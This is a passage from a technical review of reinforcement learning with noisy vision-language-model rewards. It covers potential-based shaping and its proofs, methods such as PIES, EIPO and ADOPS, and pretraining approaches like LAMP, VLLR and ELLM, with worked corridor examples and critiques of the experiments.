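- **Equivalent images should score the same.** In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a pole leaning 15 degrees left is as good as one leaning 15 degrees right. The training reduces the spread of scores among such images and increases it among images that show different situations.
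- **Small changes should have small effects.** Over a short run of steps, the score should change in proportion to the measured change in the environment's state. This penalises sudden jumps.

SAFT needs no demonstrations or success labels during this training, but someone has to choose the right rule for each environment. The second rule also needs measurements of the state, such as the car's position in MountainCar.

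In four environments, SAFT brought the VLM's reward closer to the true one. Koussios and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards differ only by scaling or potential-based shaping. The distance fell from 0.43 to 0.28 in CartPole, but only from 0.34 to 0.31 for a robot arm reaching for a target. The agents also learned faster.

These tests started from a VLM already trained on the true reward until it could partly solve the task. SAFT did not work when the starting model was too poor. The rules also correct inconsistent judgments more than consistently wrong ones. If a VLM misclassifies hovering as grasping, it may make the same error in the mirror image, which satisfies the first rule.

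As Zhou and colleagues describe it, FuRL (Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes a lightweight adjustment to the VLM's representation and trains two agents that take turns in the environment. One learns from the task reward plus the VLM's score, and the other learns from the task reward alone. Both store their experience in the same replay buffer, so if the first agent gets stuck beside the cup, the second may move on and collect experience that helps the first one escape.

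FuRL needs no demonstrations in principle, but throughout training it needs a task reward given only for success, which is the second agent's only guide. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, FuRL did better than training with the task reward alone but often levelled off below MARVL, which had target images for each stage.

### The cost of strictness in pretraining

A stricter reward does more harm in pretraining, because the agent has no task reward to learn from when the scorer misses a success. Partial successes can also be useful, since an agent that learns to touch and push a cup may later learn to lift one more easily, even though touching doesn't fulfil the instruction "pick up the cup".

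A made-up example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the VLM's score averages 0.20 when the arm is idle, 0.22 when it touches the cup and 0.26 when it lifts the cup, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each case. The table shows how often each behaviour passes a hard threshold.

| Threshold | Idle | Touching | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 97% of idle scores | 3% | 19% | 87% |
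| Above 99.9% of idle scores | 0.1% | 2% | 46% |

The higher threshold nearly eliminates false rewards for doing nothing. But touching the cup now earns a reward about a tenth as often, so an agent that has never lifted it has much less incentive to go near it.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made RARM's gate too strict. It accepted only near-copies of the demonstration, so the reward became almost as sparse as a success-only one and the agents learned less well. Huang and colleagues found that BiMI alone helped only a little in Montezuma's Revenge because it gave rewards so rarely. They acknowledge that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help exploration, and that their choice of very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

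A novelty bonus can restore some of the lost coverage, as DEIR did in Montezuma's Revenge. Alternatively, a designer can keep the threshold fairly low and limit repetition by rewarding each level of progress only once. The agent then still earns a reward for reaching the cup, but not for staying there. This approach seems better suited to pretraining than a very high threshold, although none of these studies trained agents on a filtered reward first and then on the task reward.

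The data requirements also matter more in pretraining, where the designer may not yet know the final task. One video or three demonstrations are easy to collect for a single task, but not for every instruction in a varied set like the one LAMP uses. MARVL's target images are easier to get in large numbers, because an image model can generate them. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents with generated images learned about as well as those with hand-picked ones, though less steadily. In its original form, FuRL doesn't suit pretraining, because it relies on the task reward.

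## Shaped rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Filtering a VLM's score makes false positives rarer, but the remaining ones can still change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping adds the score to the task reward in a form that can't change the best policy, however wrong the score is.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Any guess at how promising the state is will do, including a VLM's score for the camera image. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

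F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The proof adds up the discounted shaped rewards along an episode:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, the total is

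γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer removes that term by setting the final state's potential to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking.

When the potential Φ(s) is positive, the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(s) on entering state s, loses (1 − γ)Φ(s) for every step it stays, and gives back Φ(s) on leaving.

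### The corridor with a potential

In the corridor example, the goal was 10 steps to the right, the wrongly rewarded spot X was 2 steps to the left, and γ was 0.95. Suppose the designer now uses the false score b as the potential of X and gives every other square a potential of 0. Stepping onto X pays 0.95b. This happens on the second step, so it is worth 0.95 × 0.95b = 0.9025b at the start. Each further step at X costs 0.05b, and from the third step onwards these costs add up to

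0.05b × (0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 0.05b × 0.9025 / 0.05 = 0.9025b

The total is zero. An agent that leaves X on the third step loses b immediately, which is also worth 0.9025b, so it gains nothing either.

The table shows the full return, including the task reward, for three ways of using the same score. In the last column, the added reward is the change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor.

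| Behaviour | b for every step at X | Potential of b at X | Plain change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Walk to X and stay | 19b | 0 | 0.95b |
| Touch X, then walk to the goal | 0.513 + 0.95b | 0.513 | 0.513 + 0.0475b |

With the raw score, parking at X becomes the best policy once b exceeds 0.033. With the plain change in score, b must exceed 0.663, so a designer who leaves out the discount factor still removes most of the danger. With the potential, no value of b makes parking at X the best policy.

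### The conditions

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other transformation is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the rewards by a positive factor or adding a constant. Other transformations may still be safe in a particular environment. A false reward of 0.02 for every step at X does no harm in this corridor, because parking there earns only 0.38. If the goal were 30 steps away, reaching it would be worth 0.226, and the same false reward would make parking the best policy. A designer who knows the environment well can therefore use other rewards safely, but few know a robot's environment that well.

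Breaking the condition on final states can change the best policy. Suppose stepping onto X ends the episode, as knocking the cup off the table might. If X keeps its potential of b, the agent collects 0.9025b in shaping reward, and no later penalty cancels it. When b exceeds 0.70, ending the episode at X gives a higher return than walking to the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the condition also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. Otherwise, an agent could stay beside the cup until time runs out and keep part of the shaping reward.

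### Potentials that change during training

A VLM's scores change if the designer fine-tunes it while the agent is learning, as SAFT does. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. The terms cancel as before and leave −Φ(s₀, t₀). The potential does not have to converge, which Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random potentials that changed throughout training.

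The shaped reward depends on when the program looks up the potential. Suppose X has a potential of 0.5 when the agent enters, and an update lowers it to 0.2 before the agent leaves. The correct rule subtracts 0.5 when the agent leaves. If the program uses the new potential instead, it subtracts only 0.2, and the agent keeps an extra reward of 0.9025 × 0.3 = 0.27.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for simple learners, a fixed potential has the same effect as a particular starting value for the critic. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no starting value can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes.

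Bahrpeyma cautions that when the potential depends on the learner itself, for example on its critic or replay buffer, the cancellation holds for a larger problem whose states include the learner's internal state. This doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the original task is unchanged.

### Turning advice into a potential

Potentials are defined on states, but people often find it easier to give advice about actions, such as "move right or down". A designer can define a potential for each pair of state and action instead, but this can penalize the actions it was meant to encourage. If the potential is 1 for a good action and 0 for everything else, an agent that takes the good action moves from a potential of 1 to a potential of 0 and loses one point of reward.

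Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to automate the translation. Let A(s, a) be the reward that expresses the advice. A second critic learns the value of −A, so once it is accurate,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γ × (average Φ at the next step)

Rearranging this shows that γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average, so the shaped reward reproduces the advice and is still a difference in potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy stays the same as long as Φ starts at zero.

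One test of the method used a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, and the advice rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain extra reward found a loop and took longer and longer to reach the goal. An agent that received the translated advice learned faster than one without advice.

There was reason to doubt the claim. If the shaped reward equals the advice on average, the agent is in effect training on the task reward plus the advice, and bad advice can change which policy is best for that sum. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in the proof. Harutyunyan also coauthored the paper.

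A potential that depends on the action shifts the value of each action by a different amount. The agent must add the potential back before it compares actions:

true value = shaped value + Φ(s, a)

Harutyunyan and colleagues added back the potential from the start of training, which was zero. But summing the shaping rewards from time t onwards leaves a term for the potential at time t, which is no longer zero because the second critic has learned by then.

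Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of four squares where the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never converged to the best policy, even with much more exploration, but their corrected version did. With helpful advice, however, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The agent had learned its shaped values from older potentials, but it corrected them by adding back the latest one. When advice is always positive, the potentials become more negative during training, so the correction discouraged the advised actions.

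### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. One critic learns Q from the task reward and another learns Φ from the negated advice. When the agent isn't exploring at random, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent acts on Q alone. Because the advice is never added to the rewards used to learn Q, the agent converges to the best policy under the usual conditions.

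In the four-square grid, PIES found the best policy with both good and bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than an unadvised agent in the larger grid (50 runs) and at balancing a pole on a cart (30 runs). However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to suit the advice, using C = 5 for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice in the four-square grid. A designer with a noisy VLM doesn't know in advance whether its advice will be good or bad.

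In the corridor, bad advice can mislead the agent for a long time even if Q starts with the correct values, 0.630 for stepping right and 0.569 for stepping left. The false reward at X is 0.05, so the second critic's value is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 for stepping left and 0 for stepping right. The agent keeps stepping left until 0.95ξ falls below 0.061, the difference between the two Q-values, which requires ξ to be below about 0.065. With C = 100, this first happens in episode 95. PIES therefore needs substantial training after the advice has faded, especially when the correct and incorrect actions have similar values.

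### Making the mixed policy match the best task return

A schedule fades the bonus whether or not the agent still needs it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let the agent's task return decide instead. Their method, EIPO, looks for the policy with the highest total of task reward and bonus, but considers only policies that achieve the best possible task return:

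maximise J(π) + B(π), subject to J(π) = max J

J is the task return and B is the return from the bonus. In the corridor, only the policy that walks straight to the goal meets the condition, so the size of b no longer matters.

The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as a substitute. The mixed policy trains on (1 + α)r plus the bonus, where r is the task reward. α rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, giving the task reward more weight, and falls when it earns more. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from what the other collected, which works only if they behave similarly.

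Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the novelty bonus RND on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated the probability that one method would score higher than another. It was 0.49 for RND with a fixed weight against no bonus, so across all the games the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. It was 0.65 for EIPO against no bonus, and 0.59 for EIPO against a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In some games, α fell late in training because the agent needed to explore again, which a fixed schedule can't allow for.

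The guarantee holds for the ideal problem but not for the algorithm. The task-only policy may be poor, in which case matching it proves little. With a success-only reward, both policies earn nothing until one of them succeeds, so until then any behaviour satisfies the condition, including hovering beside the cup. Chen and colleagues suggest that EIPO could balance other shaped rewards too, but they tested only novelty bonuses, and its gains were less consistent with a bonus other than RND.

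### Correcting the bonus only where it changes the choice

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, adjust individual bonuses. Their method, ADOPS, uses one critic for the task reward and another for the bonus. Q and V are the task values of the action and the state under the current policy, U is the value of future bonuses, and F is the bonus for this step. The method computes how far the action falls short of the state's combined value:

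gap = [V + U(s)] − [Q + F + γU(s′)]

It then applies one of two corrections:

- **If the action is worse than the current policy for the task (Q < V):** add min(0, gap − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus if it would make the action look as good as the current policy or better.
- **Otherwise:** add max(0, gap). This raises the bonus if it would make a good action look bad.

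Suppose an agent in the corridor stands next to X and its current policy is to walk to the goal. The task value is 0.599 if it follows this policy and 0.540 if it steps onto X first. A false reward of 0.2 would raise the detour's value to 0.740, so ADOPS cuts the reward to just under 0.058, which keeps the detour slightly worse. A false reward of 0.05 would raise the detour's value only to 0.590. ADOPS leaves this reward alone because it doesn't change the choice.

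Forbes and colleagues proved that this preserves the best policies if the critics are accurate and training never settles on an "unstable" policy. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state produces a second policy that the agent would prefer to the original whenever it mixed the two. The assumption is reasonable at the end of training, but accurate critics are harder to get early on. If the agent has never succeeded, the task critic may give every action a value of zero. No action then counts as worse than the current policy, so ADOPS never lowers a false reward.

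The tests used Montezuma's Revenge with RND as the bonus. An earlier method, PBIM, strictly follows the potential-based form by adding the bonus during an episode and subtracting it all at the last step. PBIM never obtained any task reward in its few runs. The amount to subtract grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, so with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode leads to a deduction of about 23,000 at the end. The proof that the best policy is unchanged still holds, but no network can learn from rewards with deductions that large.

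Forbes and colleagues also adapted PIES to fade the novelty bonus itself. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. A version of ADOPS that kept the bonus and gradually phased in the correction beat both the PIES agent and an agent with an uncorrected bonus. The comparison with the uncorrected bonus gave p = 0.038 with 20 runs per agent, which is modest evidence because it was one of several comparisons on a single game. The drop under PIES is clearer and shows that removing a bonus can lower performance even though the task reward remains.

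### What the theorems leave open

Potential-based shaping lowers every policy's return by the same Φ(s₀), so it preserves the ranking among the policies that a neural network can represent. But the theorem doesn't cover whether training finds the best policy, or how quickly.

Even a perfect potential can fail in practice if the critic's starting values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of each square as its potential. The best action then earns a shaped reward of zero, and every other action earns less. When all the critic's values started at 1 or at −1, the agents had not converged after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action before it can tell which is best, while one that starts at −1 may keep repeating a poor action it happened to try early. Starting at 0 made learning fast but unsteady, and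 starting at 0.01 fixed the unsteadiness.

The discount factor can also turn small improvements into penalties. The shaped reward for an increase of δ in potential is positive only if

δ > (1 − γ)Φ(s) / γ

If a VLM gives the current image a score of 0.6 and γ is 0.95, the next score must be at least 0.032 higher to avoid a negative shaped reward. An arm whose real progress adds 0.01 per step is therefore penalized for every correct movement. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.006, so the same movement earns a small positive reward. As with the raw score, jumps in the VLM's score from one image to the next can easily hide this reward.

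Shaping can at first penalize the agent for reaching the goal. The step that reaches the goal earns 1 − Φ(s), because shaping subtracts at the end what it added earlier. If the last state before the goal has a potential of 2, the first success earns −1, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it. For a critic that starts at zero, Müller and Kudenko derive that potentials should lie between 0 and 1.

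A replay buffer causes no problem when the potential comes from a frozen VLM, because the potential of each image never changes. If the potential does change, Bahrpeyma describes three ways to treat stored steps. Keeping the original shaped rewards preserves what the agent received, but a random batch then mixes rewards from different versions of the potential. Recomputing both potential terms with the latest version gives a valid shaped reward, but the reward function the critic is trained on then changes with each update. Recomputing only one term stops the terms from cancelling, so the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options.

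In a 2026 preprint that Bahrpeyma reviews, Müller and Kudenko learned a potential from a VLM's preferences, updated it regularly and recomputed the stored rewards. They claimed that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma could not confirm the claim because they did not make clear whether they recomputed one term or both.

### Why the protection disappears without a task reward

Pretraining has no task reward, so a potential-based reward would be the agent's only reward. Every policy would then have the same return, −Φ(s₀). In the corridor, this return is zero whether the agent walks to the goal, stops at X or wanders at random. The theorem holds only trivially, because all policies are equally good.

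An agent may still move towards high potentials early in training, before its critic has learned about the repayments. But the return doesn't justify this preference, which fades as the critic becomes accurate. Müller and Kudenko similarly conclude that potential-based shaping can't create an incentive to end an episode in the goal rather than another final state, so that incentive has to come from the task reward.

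A designer could give the agent a lasting preference by rewarding the plain change in score, or by not setting the potential of final states to zero. In the corridor without a task reward, rewarding the plain change in score makes parking at X worth 0.95b and everything else worth less. Both methods create a preference only because they break the conditions of the theorem.

Any reward that can make an agent prefer one policy to another, whatever its formula, can make it prefer the wrong one for some task, and the designer may not yet know the task during pretraining. Suppose a pretraining reward gives policy A a return 0.2 higher than policy B from the same starting state, but B is better than A by 0.1 on some later task. If the designer added the pretraining reward to that task's reward, A would have the higher total return and the agent would learn the wrong policy.

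The other methods depend on the task reward in the same way. Without it, PIES ends with a critic that values all actions equally, both sides of EIPO's condition are zero, and ADOPS has no basis for ranking one action below another. A raw VLM score like the one in LAMP does teach the agent to prefer some behaviours even without a task reward, including behaviours the VLM scores highly by mistake. The task reward can correct those preferences only once fine-tuning begins.

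## Using the noisy reward only in pretraining

LAMP depends on that later correction. Adeniji and colleagues considered R3M's scores too jagged to use as a task reward, because an agent trained on them was unlikely to settle on a stable solution. Pretraining has looser requirements, so a reward that is often wrong may still be useful there.

### One episode of pretraining

Each pretraining episode in LAMP has six steps:

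1. The program changes the look of the room. It has 96 settings, with textures from the Ego4D videos on the walls, floor and table, and it uses RLBench's normal look about one time in five.
2. It puts a few objects on the table. In the code that Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) released, the command asks for three objects from 11 categories, including mugs, bowls and laptops.
3. It picks one of 40 sentence templates, such as "Lift the [noun] with your hands", and fills in a synonym for one of the objects. ChatGPT supplied the templates and synonyms.
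4. The arm acts until the episode ends. The policy receives the sentence as well as the camera images, so it can learn to behave differently for different instructions.
5. R3M scores every image for progress since the first one.
6. The program saves the steps in the replay buffer and trains the agent on batches from it.

The agent trains on a weighted sum of two rewards:

pretraining reward = 0.9 × novelty bonus + 0.1 × R3M score

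It also trains a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. The policy and the critic then learn from 15-step sequences that the world model generates.

### A bonus for disagreement

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced the novelty bonus that LAMP uses, called Plan2Explore. Several small networks each predict the embedding of the next camera image from the current state and action. They start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about situations the agent has rarely met. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

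D(s, a) = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here μₖ is the prediction of network k, μ̄ is the average prediction, and K is the number of networks. Suppose five networks predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for one component of the embedding. The bonus for that component is 0.1. After more experience they predict 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, and the bonus drops to 0.00025.

The bonus also fades for things that stay unpredictable. If a screen on the table showed random pictures, all the networks would learn to predict the average picture, so their predictions would stop differing. Because the agent has a world model, it can look for actions that should make the predictions differ before it tries them. Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated movement tasks, and agents that had explored without any task reward performed almost as well as agents that had received it throughout.

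Some other novelty bonuses are also biased. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day or never. At the start, an agent can either inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring or switch on a display of random digits and colours. They proved that the bonuses they analysed for rare or surprising observations favour the display, which teaches the agent nothing, while a discounted bonus for information gained favours inspection. Plan2Explore should be less prone to this bias because it rewards disagreement between networks, which approximates information gain, although the proof doesn't cover the approximation.

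### How the design limits bias

Using many instructions limits the effect of any single scoring error. Suppose R3M's score for hovering has a different error for each of the 40 templates, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The average error over all templates is then typically only about 0.008. But if R3M scores hovering 0.03 too high for every template, the average error is also 0.03. Likewise, in the multiplication experiment, a wrong answer did far more damage when the checker accepted it on every problem. Averaging over templates also helps less with long training, because the policy receives the instruction and could learn to exploit each template's error separately.

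The small weight on the R3M score makes false rewards less attractive, but only while the agent still has something new to find. Suppose R3M gives 0.3 for each step of hovering beside a cup and 0.2 for each step of pushing it. After weighting, hovering has an advantage of 0.01 per step, so pushing is the better choice as long as its novelty bonus is at least 0.011 higher than hovering's. That bonus shrinks as the networks learn what pushing does, and eventually hovering becomes the better choice. The small weight only delays the problem, which may be enough if pretraining ends first. A designer also can't tell from the weights alone how much each reward influences the agent, since that depends on the typical size of the two rewards too.

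The third protection is that fine-tuning uses the task reward. The designer chooses a sentence that roughly describes the new task and keeps it fixed. In the released code, the fine-tuning command sets the weight of the novelty bonus to 0 and the weight of the task reward to 1, so neither pretraining reward enters the new experience. The whole agent continues to train, except that only a linear layer of the critic does. Adeniji and colleagues froze the critic's other layers to keep training stable, so those layers keep the features they learned from the noisy reward.

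### Results on RLBench

Adeniji and colleagues compared LAMP with an agent trained from scratch and with one pretrained on Plan2Explore alone. The RLBench tasks included picking up a cup, pushing a button and taking the lid off a saucepan. The gripper could not rotate, so they chose tasks that don't require rotation.

LAMP learned faster than the agent trained from scratch on every reported task. It did better than Plan2Explore alone on some tasks and about equally well on others. Three runs per method are enough to support the comparison with training from scratch, but they leave the comparison with Plan2Explore uncertain. RND, the novelty bonus based on prediction error, did worse than Plan2Explore on the cup and button tasks but better on the saucepan task, where LAMP beat both.

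Surprisingly, agents that pretrained on the R3M score alone did about as well after fine-tuning as agents that pretrained on novelty alone. Agents that pretrained on a mixture of the two did best, and larger weights on novelty generally worked better. Giving the noisy R3M score a small weight therefore seems to improve the result, but in these tests the agents didn't need a small weight to avoid very poor performance.

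The designer can also reject unwanted behaviour by choosing which instruction to use in fine-tuning. For a task of placing a phone on its base, Adeniji and colleagues wrote nine alternative instructions. They ran the pretrained policy with each one, measured the task return, and fine-tuned with the one that scored highest. If one instruction makes the arm hover and another makes it grasp, this method selects the second before fine-tuning starts. The selection improved final performance. A different instruction scored highest in each of the three runs, including "The robot arm grasps the phone and sets it down".

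Pretraining takes a lot of compute time, though. On the researchers' hardware, 100,000 steps took 20 to 24 hours, compared with 16 to 19 hours for the same number of fine-tuning steps. Pretraining makes most sense when a designer reuses the same agent for several tasks.

### Six kinds of instruction

To test how much wording matters, Adeniji and colleagues pretrained agents with six styles of instruction, then fine-tuned them on picking up a cup. The examples below are for a scene with a bag.

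| Style | Verb | Noun | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always "pick up" | Name of the object | Pick up the bag |
| 2 | Relevant | Synonym | Lift the satchel by gripping it |
| 3 | Relevant | Random | Raise the vase by picking it up |
| 4 | "Irrelevant" | Synonym | Fold the purse |
| 5 | "Irrelevant" | Random | Twist the laptop |
| 6 | Shakespeare | None | Holla, Barnardo |

Style 2 worked best and style 1 also did well, but the differences among the first five styles were small. Adeniji and colleagues conclude that LAMP is robust to the choice of wording. However, the test is less demanding than it sounds, because some of the "irrelevant" phrases and "random" nouns are relevant to the task. Of the 40 "irrelevant" phrases, 12 describe grasping, lifting or otherwise taking hold of the object, such as "The [noun] is firmly grasped". The random nouns for a bag include "gift bag" and "travel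 bag".

The Shakespeare snippets are a harder test because they describe nothing the arm could do. Agents pretrained on Shakespeare did about as well as agents pretrained on relevant instructions when there was no novelty bonus, but the Shakespeare agents did much worse with the bonus.

The first half of this result suggests that the instructions' meaning contributed little when R3M was the only reward. Even with a nonsense sentence, the reward depends on the images. R3M learned to give later images in a video higher scores, so it may reward visible change whatever the sentence says. An agent that tries to change the scene would learn to move the arm and handle objects, and its world model would learn the effects of those actions. This would also explain why R3M alone and novelty alone gave similar results.

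If the agent benefits even when every reward is unrelated to its instruction, an occasional false positive shouldn't ruin pretraining. But that benefit weakens the case for using a VLM at all, since the main evidence that the VLM's judgements help comes from the mixture with novelty.

The second half is harder to explain. Adeniji and colleagues suggest that once the novelty bonus widens the agent's exploration, the agent needs relevant VLM rewards to focus on useful behaviour. But the nonsense reward would then have to mislead the agent at a weight of only 0.1 in the mixture, even though it did no visible harm at full weight and the novelty bonus alone works well. The comparison covers a single task, so chance may account for some of the difference.

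### Comparisons missing from the LAMP experiments

LAMP's task reward was dense and came from the simulator, so it guided the arm long before the arm completed the task. If an agent had learned to hover during pretraining, the task reward would have started correcting it almost at once. LAMP's results don't show how the same agent would perform with a reward given only for success.

The experiments also had no agent that kept the R3M score as its reward throughout, so although LAMP outperforms training from scratch, the results don't show how much bias it avoided by switching the score off. On the new tasks, the researchers measured only the return, not whether the arm still paused beside objects or made other movements that R3M had overrated. During pretraining, they did track a hand-written reward for reaching and grasping objects. LAMP's score on this reward rose, so the agent was learning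 some useful behaviour before the switch.

### Training only the critic on the VLM's reward

Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, give the noisy reward a much smaller role. Their method, VLLR, starts with a policy that has already learned household tasks by imitating demonstrations. Improving it with PPO requires a critic, which imitation learning doesn't provide. VLLR uses a VLM to train one:

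1. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives the instruction and a description of the rooms and objects, and splits the task into subgoals.
2. At every step, the VLM Amazon Nova Pro compares the camera images with the subgoals and estimates progress between 0 and 1.
3. After the episode, a filter removes isolated spikes from these estimates.
4. The reward at each step is the amount by which progress exceeds the highest value so far.
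5. The critic trains on this reward for 200,000 steps. The designer then drops the VLM and trains the policy.

The VLM is active for 0.4% of the 50-million-step training run on the harder tasks, and for 1% of the 20-million-step run on two easier tasks. Its errors affect the policy only through the critic, which continues to learn from other rewards after the VLM is turned off.

The filter addresses the same weakness as in RARM, where one false jump in progress can eliminate later rewards. It compares each estimate with the median of its neighbours, and sets the estimate to zero if it exceeds that median by more than 1 divided by the number of subgoals. The table shows an example with four subgoals, where the limit is 0.25 and the neighbours of the third estimate have a median of 0.15.

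| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's estimate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward without the filter | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered estimate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward with the filter | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Without the filter, the robot receives a reward of 0.8 without making progress, then no reward until its progress exceeds 0.9. The filter lets the critic learn from the real improvement at step 4.

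This works for brief errors, but if the VLM mistakes another object for the target during a dozen consecutive steps, the neighbouring steps are wrong too and the false progress passes. A gripper hovering beside a cup would produce such a lasting error. The choice of VLM may help. In a sample video of a robot searching for a laptop, Qwen reported success too early because it detected laptops that weren't there, while Nova Pro tended to recognise success late.

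The small size of the VLM's rewards also limits the damage. Progress can't exceed 1, so they add up to at most 1 per episode, whereas a real success in the second phase has a weight of 10.

### What the VLM added in VLLR

Yong and colleagues trained agents with and without each part of the method. The table gives the success rate in percent, followed in brackets by a score that also counts efficiency. A robot that succeeds in 150 steps when 100 would do scores 0.67 instead of 1.

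| Training | Fetching an object | Finding an object | Finding an object by its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only reward | 65.2 (54.7) | 85.0 (67.6) | 79.7 (70.6) |
| With self-certainty bonus | 69.2 (60.4) | 86.7 (76.6) | 89.7 (76.5) |
| With VLM-trained critic | 68.0 (63.8) | 87.1 (77.5) | 89.0 (77.1) |
| With both | 70.7 (63.2) | 87.6 (77.7) | 90.1 (78.2) |

On its own, the VLM-trained critic raised success by 2 to 9 points and efficiency by 6 to 10. When added to the self-certainty bonus, it raised success by at most 1.5 points and efficiency by at most 2.8. These figures fit Yong and colleagues' statement that the critic mainly improves efficiency. But they don't report how much results varied between training runs, and their success-only figures match those of FLaRe, an earlier method whose results they use as a baseline. Differences of a point or two may therefore not reflect a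 real effect.

The self-certainty bonus remains active throughout the second phase, so the task reward doesn't have the field to itself. The bonus rewards the policy for concentrating its probability on a few actions:

bonus = −(1/20) Σ log(20 πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the probability of action i, and the robot has 20 possible actions. The bonus is 0 if all actions are equally likely, and about 1.39 if one has a probability of 0.81 and the others 0.01 each. The bonus has a weight of 0.1, so 72 steps with the larger bonus earn as much as one success, before discounting. A robot could in principle earn reward by acting confidently without finishing the task. Success rates rose at the chosen weight, but Yong and colleagues report that performance collapsed when the weight was too large.

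Like LAMP, the study by Yong and colleagues didn't include an agent trained with the VLM's reward until the end. They dropped the VLM because calling it at every step was too slow and expensive. Any reduction in bias was a side benefit that they didn't measure.

### Goals from a language model

A designer can also let a model choose what the agent should practise. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called ELLM, tested mainly in the survival game Crafter. A language model reads a description of the scene and suggests goals such as "chop tree". A program describes what the agent has just done, and the agent receives a reward if that description is similar enough to one of the goals. Each goal earns a reward only once per episode, because agents otherwise repeated a few easy goals.

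About 16% of the goals suggested to ELLM agents made no sense, such as "mine grass", but 32% of the goals that earned a reward were of this kind. One reason is that agents could never achieve the impossible suggestions, so achievable nonsense made up a larger share of the rewarded goals. Even so, ELLM agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with nine for agents with a perfect source of goals and fewer than three for agents that only sought novelty.

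Du and colleagues then replaced the program's descriptions with those of a trained captioning model. The model missed about 11% of achievements and produced many false positives, often for goals that shared a word with what the agent had done. For example, an agent that chopped a tree usually also earned the reward for chopping grass. Pretraining performance fell but remained fairly good.

In one case, a missing goal did more lasting harm. The language model never generated the goal of making a wooden pickaxe, so pretraining never rewarded the agent for learning to make one.

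For the final tasks in Crafter, direct fine-tuning worked badly, even for agents pretrained on correct rewards. Du and colleagues instead trained a new agent on the task reward and used the pretrained policy only for exploration. The new agent replaced half of its random actions with actions from the pretrained policy. If exploration falls to 1% of steps, the pretrained policy chooses only about one action in 200. Its mistakes can waste some of the new agent's time, but the new agent never trains on the pretraining rewards.

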